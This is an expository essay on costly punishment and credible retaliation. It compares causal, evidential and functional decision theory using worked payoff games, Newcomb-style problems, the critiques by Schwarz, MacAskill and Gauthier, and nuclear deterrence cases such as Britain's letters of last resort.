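# Costly punishment and credible retaliation under causal and functional decision theory

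## Threats, credibility and three theories of choice

Costly punishment harms a defector and also leaves the punisher worse off at the moment of acting. A defector is someone who has broken an agreement or taken advantage of another party's restraint. A firm that starts a ruinous price war against a rival who undercut it is engaging in costly punishment, and so is a person who spends more on a lawsuit than the damages could bring in. Such punishment can deter others from defecting if they expect it. Game theorists call a threat credible when the other side expects the threatener to carry it out if its condition is met.

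Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose, and decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent should carry out a costly punishment. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best effects. Punishing after the fact often has only bad effects, and then the injured party should not punish. According to functional decision theory (FDT), a newer rival, an agent should choose the best output for its decision procedure. Punishing can be the better choice under FDT, because somebody may have foreseen that output and refrained from defecting as a result. Evidential decision theory (EDT), on which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, usually agrees with CDT once the agent has seen the defection.

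### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

The difficulty is older than these theories. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used the word "threat" only for an act that the threatener would plainly prefer not to carry out when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. He is making a threat if he says he will shoot, because he would rather not have to do it.

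Promises also have a credibility problem, but Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. A threat that works therefore places no burden on its maker, who might as well threaten something enormous. Schelling accepted this reasoning except when a threat's size makes it hard to believe.

Promises and threats also differ in who wants them kept. Someone who has done his part of a bargain wants the other side to deliver, and will complain, sue or stay away in future if it does not. Once a threat has failed, however, it has no deterrent value left, and Schelling observed that both parties then have an interest in undoing the commitment. The person under threat can foresee that both will want to avoid the mutual damage, so he has reason to disbelieve the threat from the start.

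Schelling argued that the threatener must visibly change his own incentives beforehand. He can stake his reputation on following through, sign a contract with a third party that penalises backing down, or hand the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat. He can also remove the option of retreat, like a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. If a man threatens to blow up the room unless his companion closes the window, but has made no such commitment, his companion will not believe him and will leave the window open.

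Some threats need less help to be credible. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling contrasted two British decisions. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had first worked out whether this was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland was a matter of policy rather than reflex, and an opponent could more reasonably have doubted it in advance.

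Whether a threat is plausible depends on whether the threatener would rather carry it out than not when the time comes, and so on how his own outcomes compare with each other. Schelling and Slantchev both reject the idea that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener.

### Solving a game from its last move

A small game of Schelling's makes the reasoning exact. He labels the moves with numerals, but they could be described as follows. The first player either grabs or holds back. The second player sees her move and either gives way or fights. If she grabs and he gives way, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If she grabs and he fights, both get 0. If she holds back and he gives way, she gets 1 and he gets more than 1.

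Backward induction means solving a game from its last move to its first, assuming that each player does what is best for them at that point. After a grab, the second player gets 1 if he gives way and 0 if he doesn't, so he gives way. The first player can work this out, so she grabs, because grabbing gets her 2 and holding back gets her 1.

Now suppose he announces that he will fight any grab. If she believes him, grabbing is worth 0 to her and holding back is worth 1, so she holds back and he gets what he wanted without fighting. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. His plan to fight doesn't lower his payoff, because she never grabs. But if she does grab, he again has to choose between 1 and 0.

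Subgame perfection rules out such equilibria by requiring a strategy to be a best response at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Fighting after a grab is not a best response, so the threat does not meet this requirement. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces much of this way of analysing games to Schelling. Theorists in the 1950s had mostly worked with models that left out the order of moves, but Schelling's examples depended on timing and commitment. Reinhard Selten, who credited Schelling with seeing how much the power to commit matters, was among those who then built the tools for studying games move by move.

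A real commitment makes the threat to fight credible because it changes the game. Suppose the second player has arranged to forfeit some sum if he gives way to a grab. If the forfeit is larger than 1, fighting becomes his better option after a grab. Backward induction then predicts that he would fight, so the first player does not grab. If the forfeit is smaller than 1, he still gives way after a grab and loses the forfeit as well.

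### What "if I punished" means

Backward induction assumes that a player at the last move should consider only the future effects of his act. CDT justifies this assumption, but FDT contradicts it.

Under all three theories, an agent should maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent performs the act. The theories differ over the meaning of "if". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the three versions of expected utility in nearly the same form. In their formulas, E is the expected value, U the utility of the outcome, a the act under consideration and x what the agent has observed.

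- **EDT:** choose the a that maximises E(U | ACT = a, OBS = x)
- **CDT:** choose the a that maximises E(U | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- **FDT:** choose the a that maximises E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The EDT formula conditions on the act. The agent supposes she learns that she has done a, revises all her beliefs accordingly, and judges how good she then expects the outcome to be. Her evaluation therefore includes correlations between the act and things it does not affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second, even though the first toss does not affect the second.

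CDT excludes such evidence with the "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent sets the act directly to *a*, updates whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else unchanged, including what other people have already thought or done.

The FDT formula applies the same operator to FDT(P, G, x), the output of the agent's decision function, where P stands for her beliefs, G for a map of what depends on what, and x for what she has observed. When she imagines that this output is different, she also imagines a difference in everything that depends on it, including her own act and the forecast of anyone who worked out beforehand what she would do. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. A good prediction of a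 decision matches the decision in much the same way.

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, CDT leads to a different choice from EDT and FDT. An open box holds a thousand dollars. A closed box holds a million if a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, predicted that the agent would take only the closed box; otherwise it is empty. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses between the closed box and both boxes. Under CDT she should take both, because her choice cannot change what is in the closed box and the open box adds a thousand dollars either way. Under EDT she should take only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it holds the million. Under FDT she should also take only the closed box, because the prediction depended on the output she is now choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate an expected value of 990,000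 dollars for taking the closed box alone and 11,000 dollars for taking both.

### Acts, policies and updating

Unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem, an injured party deciding whether to punish already knows what the other side predicted, because he has seen the defection. His situation is closer to a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second one only if she foresees that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave the thousand in the first.

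Here EDT agrees with CDT instead of FDT. The agent can already see the million, so leaving the thousand gives her no further evidence about whether it is there, and both EDT and CDT recommend taking everything. FDT still recommends leaving the thousand. A capable predictor foresees that a CDT or EDT agent would take everything, so it nearly always leaves the second box empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives expected winnings of about 11,000 dollars for a CDT or EDT agent and 990,010 dollars for one who had committed in advance to leave the thousand whenever she saw the million.

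The difference comes from updating. An agent who updates on an observation discards the possibilities it rules out and weighs her options by those that remain. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before the observation and follows it afterwards. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation she might meet, such as "punish if they defect, otherwise leave them alone", whereas an act is what she does in the situation at hand. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, though choosing policies rather than acts makes no difference in their own examples. MacDermott and colleagues define FDT this way, as maximising E(U | do(POLICY = π)), which does not condition on any observation.

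That omission matters a great deal, because MacDermott and colleagues show that an agent who chooses among policies but first conditions on what she has seen ends up with the same recommendations as if she had chosen an act. They also find that an updateless version of CDT would leave the thousand in the transparent case, since an agent's policy is one of the causes of the prediction. It would still defect against a twin who runs the same source code, because cooperating there requires FDT's wider notion of dependence. So much of the disagreement between FDT and CDT over punishment may be about whether to keep treating a possibility as relevant after learning that it did not happen, and have little to do with logic or computation.

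Defenders of CDT can reply that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to leave the thousand even though the act itself is irrational, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Applied to punishment, this is roughly Schelling's position that an agent should use whatever device is available to become someone who will retaliate, before the other side moves. An agent who has failed to do so has no reason to retaliate once the harm is done. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd that the correct theory of rational choice should advise agents to stop following it. On their view, an agent can simply act as she would have wished to bind herself to act, without using resources to bind herself first.

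Threats are a harder case for this view than promises. The philosopher David Gauthier, a forerunner of FDT, thought it rational to keep a costly commitment only if doing so left one no worse off than never having made it. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* illustrates this condition with a traveller dying in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if she can tell that he will pay her later. Paying leaves him poorer but alive, so he meets the condition. A punisher whose threat has failed does not, because he has suffered the defection anyway and punishing adds to the loss. FDT has no such condition, so an agent who follows it carries out any policy that was worth having beforehand, even if all the benefit lay in situations that never arose.

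### The standing of functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed FDT at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The idea developed almost entirely outside universities, through long discussions on the web forum LessWrong to which the computer scientist Wei Dai was one of the main contributors. FDT is still a minority view in academic philosophy, where CDT and EDT are the standard options, but *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* reports that it is getting more attention.

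FDT's largest technical gap is that the dependence it relies on has no agreed formal definition. The FDT formula needs the map G, which has to include how other things would differ if a mathematical function had a different output. But a function's output is logically necessary, so the agent has to reason about something impossible. There are established methods for inferring causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that none exist for logical structure, and call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues agree that no one can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know.

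FDT gives a reason to punish only to the extent that someone's conduct depended on the punisher's decision procedure, and there is no accepted way to measure that extent. This matters little in Newcomb's problem, which stipulates a predictor who is nearly always right. The dependence is harder to judge with real defectors, who may have studied the punisher closely, relied on a hunch about people in general, or never considered the chance of retaliation.

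However, Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three formulas give the same answer whenever the agent's act causes everything correlated with it, apart from the decision procedure behind it. If punishing today causes better treatment tomorrow, CDT counts that benefit just as FDT does. A causal reasoner who retaliates is therefore no evidence against CDT. The theories disagree about a particular case only if they recommend different acts after a defection, given the same payoffs and beliefs.

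## A single defection with no future

The theories are easiest to compare when two strangers deal with each other only once, in private. Punishing a defection can't earn the injured party a reputation or better treatment later, so a causal reasoner would lose something by punishing and gain nothing.

Two players, A and B, move in turn. A moves first and either cooperates or defects. If she defects, she gains g = 3 and B loses h = 5. B sees her move and can then punish her, in which case he loses c = 2 and she loses d = 6. If she cooperates and he doesn't punish her, both get 0.

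| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| A defects, B lets it pass | 3 | −5 |
| A defects, B punishes | −3 | −7 |

Backward induction starts with B's choice. After a defection, he gets −5 if he lets it pass and −7 if he punishes, so he lets it pass. A can work this out, so she defects and gets 3 rather than the 0 she would get by cooperating, and B ends with −5.

A defects because she knows that B, once injured, will have no reason to punish her. The punishment would be severe enough to deter her if she expected it. Her expected gain from defecting is 3 minus 6 times the chance of punishment, so she would cooperate if she thought punishment more likely than not, and she would lose 3 by defecting if punishment were certain.

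### What a punishing policy is worth

Now suppose A forecasts B's response before she moves, and defects only if she expects him not to retaliate. Her forecast is right with probability q, whether or not B is disposed to retaliate.

If B's policy is to punish, A foresees this with probability q and cooperates, so B gets 0. With probability 1 − q, A wrongly expects B to be lenient and defects. B then punishes her and loses h + c. The policy's expected value for B is −(1 − q)(h + c).

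If B's policy is not to punish defection, A predicts this with probability q and defects, and B loses h. Otherwise, A wrongly expects punishment and cooperates. B's expected payoff from this policy is −qh.

Punishing is therefore the better policy when (1 − q)(h + c) is less than qh, that is, when q exceeds (h + c)/(2h + c). With these payoffs the threshold is 7/12, or about 0.58.

| Accuracy q | Policy of punishing | Policy of letting it pass |
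|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.6 | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.7 | −4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −5 |

A forecaster only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. The threshold rises with the cost of punishing, c. If c were 20 instead of 2, q would have to exceed 0.83. Yudkowsky and Soares find a similar threshold for the victim of a blackmailer who wants 1,000 dollars and can do a million dollars of damage. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09 per cent of the time, a policy of refusing loses 900 dollars on average, so under FDT the victim should refuse. At an error rate a little above 0.1 per cent, the victim should pay.

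However, q must measure how accurately A predicts B in particular. Suppose that nine people in ten leave defections unpunished, and A knows only this, so she expects leniency from everyone. She is right 90 per cent of the time, but she defects against punishers and non-punishers alike, so a punisher gets −7 every time. Punishing is the better policy only if being a punisher cuts the chance of a defection by more than c/(h + c), which is two sevenths with these payoffs.

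Some people will also defect whatever they expect B to do, perhaps because they value the gain at more than the 6 they stand to lose, or because they never think about retaliation. Let e be the share of such people among the As that B might meet. Against one of them, a policy of punishing deters nothing and leaves B worse off by 2. Against everyone else, when q is 0.9, it improves his average result from −4.5 to −0.7, a gain of 3.8. The policy benefits B on average as long as 3.8(1 − e) is greater than 2e, so e must be below about 0.66. With a weaker forecaster, at q = 0.6, the gain from each deterrable person is only 0.2, and the policy stops benefiting B once e passes 0.09.

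An uncomfortable consequence is that, under FDT, B may have to punish a defector whom he probably could not have deterred. Suppose that q = 0.9 and that half of all As are undeterrable, which is well within the limit. A punisher will then suffer 55 defections in every 100 encounters, 50 from As whom nothing would have stopped and 5 from As who misjudged him. So when B faces a defector, he can be about 91 per cent sure that no policy of his could have deterred her. If he could recognise the undeterrable, he would do better to punish only the other defectors, though other people would then have a reason to pose as undeterrable.

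### Why EDT sides with CDT

EDT treats an agent's own conduct as evidence, so one might expect it to favour punishing. A is a good forecaster, so A seldom defects against someone who punishes. If B learned that he was a punisher before learning what A had done, this would be good news, because at q = 0.9 his expected payoff would rise from −4.5 to −0.7.

Once B has seen A defect, punishing is no longer good news for him. EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, and B now knows that A defected, whether or not he punishes. Punishing would be evidence that A had misjudged him, but that doesn't improve his payoff. EDT therefore recommends letting the defection pass, which has an expected utility of −5, compared with −7 for punishing.

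The three theories part company one at a time if B has a device that will punish a defection automatically, without his having to look. Assume that q is 0.9, that nobody is undeterrable, and that A forecasts how the device will end up set. Whether B should set it to punish depends on when he gets to choose:

| When B sets the device | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A makes her forecast | Punish | Punish | Punish |
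| After A has moved, before B has looked | Let it pass | Punish | Punish |
| After B has seen the defection | Let it pass | Let it pass | Punish |

In the first row, setting the device to punish causes A to expect punishment, which is enough for CDT to recommend that setting. In the second row, A has already moved. B's setting cannot affect her move and can only add 2 to his losses if she defected, so CDT gives him no reason to punish. Under EDT, the setting is still evidence about what she foresaw, and therefore about what she did. In the last row, B has seen what she did, so the setting gives him no further evidence about it.

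The second and third rows differ only in what B knows. CDT and EDT disagree in the second row because they treat causation differently, while EDT and FDT disagree in the third because only EDT updates on the defection. An evidential reasoner who judged whole policies without first conditioning on the defection would punish, as an FDT agent would.

So knowing more can leave an EDT agent worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, such an agent would pay for a blindfold. If B followed EDT, he would likewise pay up to 3.8 to set the device before he looked. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, since economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make him worse off. FDT agents have no use for a blindfold because they would respond the same way with or without it.

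### A defection that could not have happened

If A's forecasts are perfect, A never defects against a punisher. Under FDT, B still chooses to punish when he sees a defection, even though that choice rules out the situation he is in.

In an exchange published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an anonymous defender of standard game theory raised a similar worry with Soares, suspecting that problems with perfect predictors are often self-contradictory. Soares answered that any deterministic agent weighing several options imagines things that will not happen, since it will take only one. CDT and FDT disagree about which impossibilities an agent should imagine. Under CDT, B imagines punishing while A's forecast stays as it was, which cannot happen if she is never wrong. Under FDT, he imagines punishing and A having cooperated, which contradicts what he sees.

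Soares also explains why a choice in an impossible situation could matter, writing that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". While A is making her forecast, she does not know which situations can arise. To predict how B would respond to a defection, she has to imagine him facing one. If the B she imagines would punish her, she cooperates, and the defection never happens.

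This oddity also arises outside FDT. Benjamin Levinstein, who wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017) with Soares, compares it to backward induction, in which a theorist may have to ask what a rational player would do at a point that only irrational play could have reached. Both methods consider unreached situations, but subgame perfection requires the best response at the unreached point considered by itself, while FDT picks a response for its effect on whether play gets there.

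If the forecaster is fallible, a punisher can meet a defector through bad luck, without any contradiction. At q = 0.99, this happens to one punisher in a hundred. He knows that the forecaster mispredicted him, and he loses 2 by carrying out a policy that benefited the other ninety-nine. If B had believed that A was infallible, the defection would be a good reason to stop believing it.

### Choosing whole policies

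The FDT formula evaluates what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave a certain output for one particular observation. In this game, that output alone does not determine B's payoff. If the output for a defection is "punish", A probably cooperates, and B's payoff then depends on how he responds to cooperation.

Yudkowsky and Soares meet the same gap in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. To value leaving the thousand dollars when the second box is full, their agent needs some probability for what she would do if it were empty. The exact figure makes no difference there, but in the punishment game it can make all the difference. B could respond to the two possible moves in four ways. Suppose that A foresees his policy perfectly and makes her best reply:

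| After a defection B will | After cooperation B will | A | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish | Leave her alone | Cooperates | 0 |
| Let it pass | Leave her alone | Defects | −5 |
| Let it pass | Punish | Defects | −5 |
| Punish | Punish | Defects | −7 |

B does worst in the last row because someone who faces punishment either way would rather defect and lose 3 than cooperate and lose 6. So punishing a defection leaves B with 0 or −7, depending on how he treats people who cooperate. Suppose he started from the absurd policy in the third row and reconsidered one response at a time. Changing his response to defection would take him to −7, and changing his response to cooperation would leave him at −5. He would have to change both to reach 0.

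Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later made his report public. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different output for one problem may hold its outputs for other problems fixed. If the agent may not, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem. Choosing the whole policy at once removes this difficulty within a single game, because B no longer has to hold one response fixed while evaluating the other.

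This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the version of FDT that selects policies. As far as they can tell, the choice of version matters only in problems with several agents, and punishment always involves more than one agent. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, whose central idea is to choose policies in this way.

### Good dispositions and irrational acts

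Nobody in this debate disputes that, at q = 0.9, people disposed to punish average −0.7 and people disposed to let defections pass average −4.5. Nor does anyone dispute that a person who has just suffered a defection will lose 2 more by punishing it. The main objection to FDT is that the first fact is about dispositions and the second is about acts, and B is now choosing an act.

Schwarz illustrates the objection with a blackmailer who will ruin an agent unless the agent pays him one dollar. The agent is certain that nothing similar will ever happen to him again. Under FDT, he should refuse, on the grounds that people who refuse seldom attract blackmailers. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Similarly, B would have liked A to cooperate, but she has defected, and he can only choose between −5 and −7.

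The philosopher William MacAskill turned this thought into a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Under this principle, an agent who knows for certain his situation and the payoff of each act should take the act with the highest payoff. MacAskill considers it a constraint on any plausible decision theory, and FDT violates it. In his main example, an agent can see a live bomb in one of two open boxes. The other box is safe but costs a little money. An almost infallible predictor planted the bomb because she expected the agent to take the safe box. Under FDT, he should take the box with the bomb.

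The punishment game violates the principle just as clearly. B loses far less than the man with the bomb, but the situation is also less contrived. An agent whose policy is to take the box even if it contains a bomb will almost never find one there, whereas at q = 0.9 one punisher in ten will have to punish at a loss.

Causal decision theorists can also explain where they think the FDT agent's reasoning goes wrong. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, distinguishes two readings of a sentence like "If I punish, A will have expected it." On the first, B is saying what he would conclude if he learned that he was going to punish, which may be reasonable before he has seen A's move. On the second, he is saying that if he *were* to punish, A would have expected it, which is false if she expects him to be lenient. Gibbard holds that only the second kind of conditional should guide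 a choice.

His illustration is a man who has won prizes of 58 and 67 dollars and can collect them only if he states the correct total. Because the man is good at arithmetic, he can truly say that if he is going to answer 130, then 130 is the total. It would still be foolish to answer 130 for that reason, because the total is 125.

An FDT agent would not answer 130 either. The total owed does not depend on how the man adds, so when he imagines giving another answer, he should imagine the same total. A's forecast, by contrast, depends on how B decides, because she made it by working out what he would do. The distinction is sensible, but FDT still lacks the general account of what depends on an agent's decision procedure that is needed to draw it in other cases. Soares and Levinstein concede that the theory also needs a measure of how similar two procedures are, which matters for punishment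 because A probably does not use B's decision procedure.

Defenders of FDT can reply to the objection more directly by asking what a theory of rational choice is for. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that supporters of all three theories would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted in life. They find it strange that the correct theory would be one that parents want to hide from their children. In their view, an act's rationality cannot be separated from how well people who are disposed to perform it fare.

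Schwarz answers that this depends on whom one counts. Among people facing a defector, those who follow CDT do better by 2. Among everybody, including those whom A left alone, those who follow FDT do better by 3.8. He accepts that the second comparison is the right one for an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. But he denies that it settles what the agent ought to do at a given moment, and admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

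Schwarz also doubts that the engineer would need FDT, because a causal reasoner who values revenge would deter people too. If B got satisfaction worth more than 2 from getting even, punishing would be his best act after a defection even under CDT, and A would foresee it. Schwarz thinks that such an agent, who cares what happens to others, would do well in a world like ours.

The vengeful man and the FDT agent sometimes behave differently. A vengeful B would want revenge just as much if three quarters of the As he might meet were undeterrable, or if A didn't know what he was like, so he would keep punishing and lose 2 each time. An FDT agent stops punishing when the policy is no longer worth it. Vengefulness is cruder, but it doesn't require B to estimate q and e, and an agent who estimated them badly could do worse than a vengeful one.

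### Could FDT be a theory of commitment?

Under all three theories, B should bind himself to punish if he can do so before A makes her forecast. Even without knowing who A is, he could resolve today that in every future situation he will do whatever he would have wanted to commit himself to. This resolution is rational under CDT because of its effects, and somebody who kept it would from then on act much as FDT recommends. This suggests that CDT and FDT do not conflict, because CDT is about which acts are rational and FDT is about which commitments to make.

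Schwarz gives a version of this reading in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. An agent who has bound himself makes no decision when the time comes and carries out the plan like an automaton. Schwarz remarks that game theory is full of rational agents who suffer because they cannot make credible threats, and that a capacity for binding might help them. He classes FDT, along with a theory by Justin Fisher and another by Christopher Meacham, as a generalisation of binding oneself before knowing what problems lie ahead. If B had bound himself to punish, he would punish, and binding himself might have been rational, but it would not follow that punishing was a rational decision.

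Even then, Schwarz is not convinced that pre-emptive binding is worthwhile. He imagines a demon who rewards people for being disposed to take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. In her game, someone committed to taking one box in the original problem gets 1,000 dollars, while someone committed to taking both gets 1,001,000. A punisher could face something similar if a potential business partner shunned anyone willing to accept a loss to harm another person. Yudkowsky and Soares would call such cases unfair because the outcome depends on what the agent would do in some other problem, but Schwarz thinks they are no more unfair than Newcomb's problem itself. Even if they are unfair, B could lose more in such cases than he gains from deterrence. Whether he should commit to punishing therefore depends partly on how many people exploit leniency compared with how many avoid the vindictive.

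In the exchange with MIRI's correspondent, Soares agrees that anyone able to commit himself should commit now to following FDT in all problems that begin in his future, and says that every CDT agent ought in principle to agree. But he has also committed to following FDT in problems that began in his past, and CDT does not support that commitment. Suppose that A studied B last year, predicted how he would behave, and will act on that forecast tomorrow. If B commits himself today without A seeing it, he will not change what she does. A causal reasoner therefore has no reason to commit to punishing her, whereas an FDT agent should punish her if her forecast was good enough. This difference may hardly matter for a person whom nobody has studied closely, but it would matter more for an agent whose workings others had been able to inspect for years.

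FDT also takes into account more than the effects of any commitment B could make. An agent following FDT considers what would happen if the theory itself recommended something different, which would affect everyone who follows it. In Schwarz's example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist. He prefers a miserable existence to none, so under FDT he should have children, even though no resolution of his could have influenced his father.

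The two readings also differ on what B should do if he never made a resolution. On the commitment reading, he has missed his chance to commit and should let the defection pass, but under FDT he should still punish her. FDT and CDT therefore still recommend different actions in this case, whatever one calls them.

The commitment reading also raises a problem for CDT. *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* by Schwarz describes the intuition that an agent should be able to rationally carry out any plan he can rationally choose. Schwarz finds that some forms of CDT violate this principle even when the agent learns nothing new about the world between choices. In the punishment game, B does learn that A has defected. But his plan already covered that event, so it is hard to see why the news should count as a reason to abandon it. Gauthier's condition offers one answer, since it would release B from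 a commitment that has left him worse off than if he had never made it.

Soares says he needs only the ordinary human ability to keep a promise to follow through, but he allows that some people may lack the willpower. If B lacks it, he can't deter A. A is forecasting what B will do once he has lost 5 and punishing would mean losing 2 more, and a good forecaster will see that B wouldn't punish, and so will defect.

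## Retaliation after a nuclear attack

Philosophers first argued at length about failed threats in the 1970s and 1980s, with nuclear threats in mind. Suppose an enemy has devastated a country, and whoever still commands its weapons must decide whether to strike back, though doing so would save no one. The payoffs resemble those of the punishment game, except that the punisher would do about as much harm as he had suffered, mostly to people who had no say in the attack.

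### The letters of last resort

British prime ministers have to decide in advance what their submarines should do in this situation. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, one of his first tasks was to write four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each Vanguard-class submarine that carries Britain's Trident missiles. According to *Nowy premier Zjednoczonego Królestwa i listy ostateczne*, from the Polish site Portal Obronny, the Chief of the Defence Staff first briefs the new prime minister on things like what a single missile can do. The prime minister then writes the letters alone, and each one goes into a safe on board the submarine.

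A commander opens the letter only if he judges that an attack has destroyed the country and that he can no longer reach the government. One reported check is whether he can still receive BBC Radio 4. The letter is meant for use when both the prime minister and the deputy chosen to decide in his place are dead or incapacitated.

Press accounts list four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, put the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia, or let the commander use his own judgement. The contents are secret, and the old letters are destroyed unread after a change of prime minister. The Serbian broadcaster Pink, citing Sky News, reports in *Prvi zadatak novog britanskog premijera* that few former prime ministers have revealed what they wrote.

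### Intending what it would be wrong to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate. It cannot rely on a bluff, which leaks or espionage would probably expose. The intention would very probably deter the enemy, and the retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. But if the enemy attacked anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and its fallout might wipe out the human race.

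Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Moral philosophers had generally assumed the opposite, because most intentions have no important effects apart from the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention, however, works by influencing somebody else, and if it succeeds, the occasion to carry it out never arises.

He also argued that a rational and morally good leader could not form this intention, even though forming it would be right. The leader knows that he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and a rational intention has to rest on reasons for the act itself. A determined pledge to retaliate would not be enough. The leader would first have to change his own values, perhaps through re-education that left him caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. It might therefore be right for a good person to corrupt himself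 in this way.

In 1983 Kavka published a puzzle that isolates the problem of forming such an intention. In Gauthier's version, from *Assure and Threaten* (1994), a wealthy scholar will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if he believes she intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. Kavka thought that drinking would be irrational, since by morning it could only make her ill. But she can foresee this before midnight, and it is hard to see how she could intend to do something she knows she will have no reason to do.

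The puzzle does not require a perfect judge of intentions. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) models the scholar's judgement as a lie detector and cites estimates that current methods are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. At 75 per cent, a person who truthfully said that she intended to drink would have a 75 per cent chance of getting the million, and a person who lied would have a 25 per cent chance, so the intention would still be worth half a million dollars on average.

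### Lewis against Gauthier

In a 1984 paper on deterrence, Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent policy, it is also rational to perform the acts that the policy requires. As he later described this view, someone whose threat has failed should carry it out if it was worth making on what he knew then and he is now in the situation he envisaged if it failed. This holds even if he expected the threat to fail but thought the possible benefit large enough to justify the risk. The view is close to FDT, which also judges retaliation by what the policy was worth beforehand.

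The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kavka instead. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis (1984) held that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. He applied this to both rationality and morality. He thought moral and rational verdicts coincide when a person's aims are good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them irrationally.

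Lewis conceded to Gauthier that people who gave themselves an intention to retaliate would have to give themselves a desire strong enough to act on, and that retaliating would then satisfy that desire. But he replied that retaliation would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would conflict with everything else the person wanted. Parfit (2001), who also thought that it could be irrational to act on a useful disposition, added that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. A disposition to retaliate is useful while an attack can still be prevented, but if its usefulness is what makes it rational to act on, that reason seems to no longer apply once the missiles have landed.

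However, Lewis thought the paradox did not apply to actual American deterrence. After a large attack, the president would know that there had been many explosions, but not how much of the country would survive or how many missiles the enemy had left. A counterattack might disarm the enemy or stop the war, or it might achieve nothing. Since the president could never know that only vengeance remained, his intention could be to strike back only if that seemed right at the time. Lewis believed this intention was frightening enough to deter anyone, because even a strike aimed solely at unfired missiles would also destroy much else.

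Letters of last resort come closer to the paradox, because a commander opens one only after concluding that his country has been destroyed. Even then, he could not tell from a silent radio whether there were survivors whom a counterattack might protect or endanger.

### Gauthier's second thoughts

By 1994 Gauthier no longer defended carrying out failed threats, but he still thought it rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would leave one better off. His main example is a farmer whose crops will ripen a week before his neighbour's. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help him only if he expects help in return. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will have no further use for a good reputation. Under CDT, he should leave without returning the favour once the neighbour has helped him. But if he knows he would do this, he cannot sincerely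 promise to help, so he ends up harvesting alone.

Gauthier considered this a fault in the theory. He proposed judging a way of deliberating by all its effects on how well the agent's life goes, including the opportunities it opens up. For example, a farmer whose way of deliberating allows him to keep his word can get help with his harvest.

Not every commitment should be kept, though. Gauthier first considered a rule that allows only acts compatible with one's earlier commitments. Under this rule, a man would have to keep a rash promise to meet somebody even if he needed the time to prepare for a crucial interview. Gauthier then tried restricting the rule to commitments that were rational to make. But then a buyer who offered 100 dollars when he should have known that the seller would accept 50 could refuse to pay the 100, and nobody would want to deal with such a buyer.

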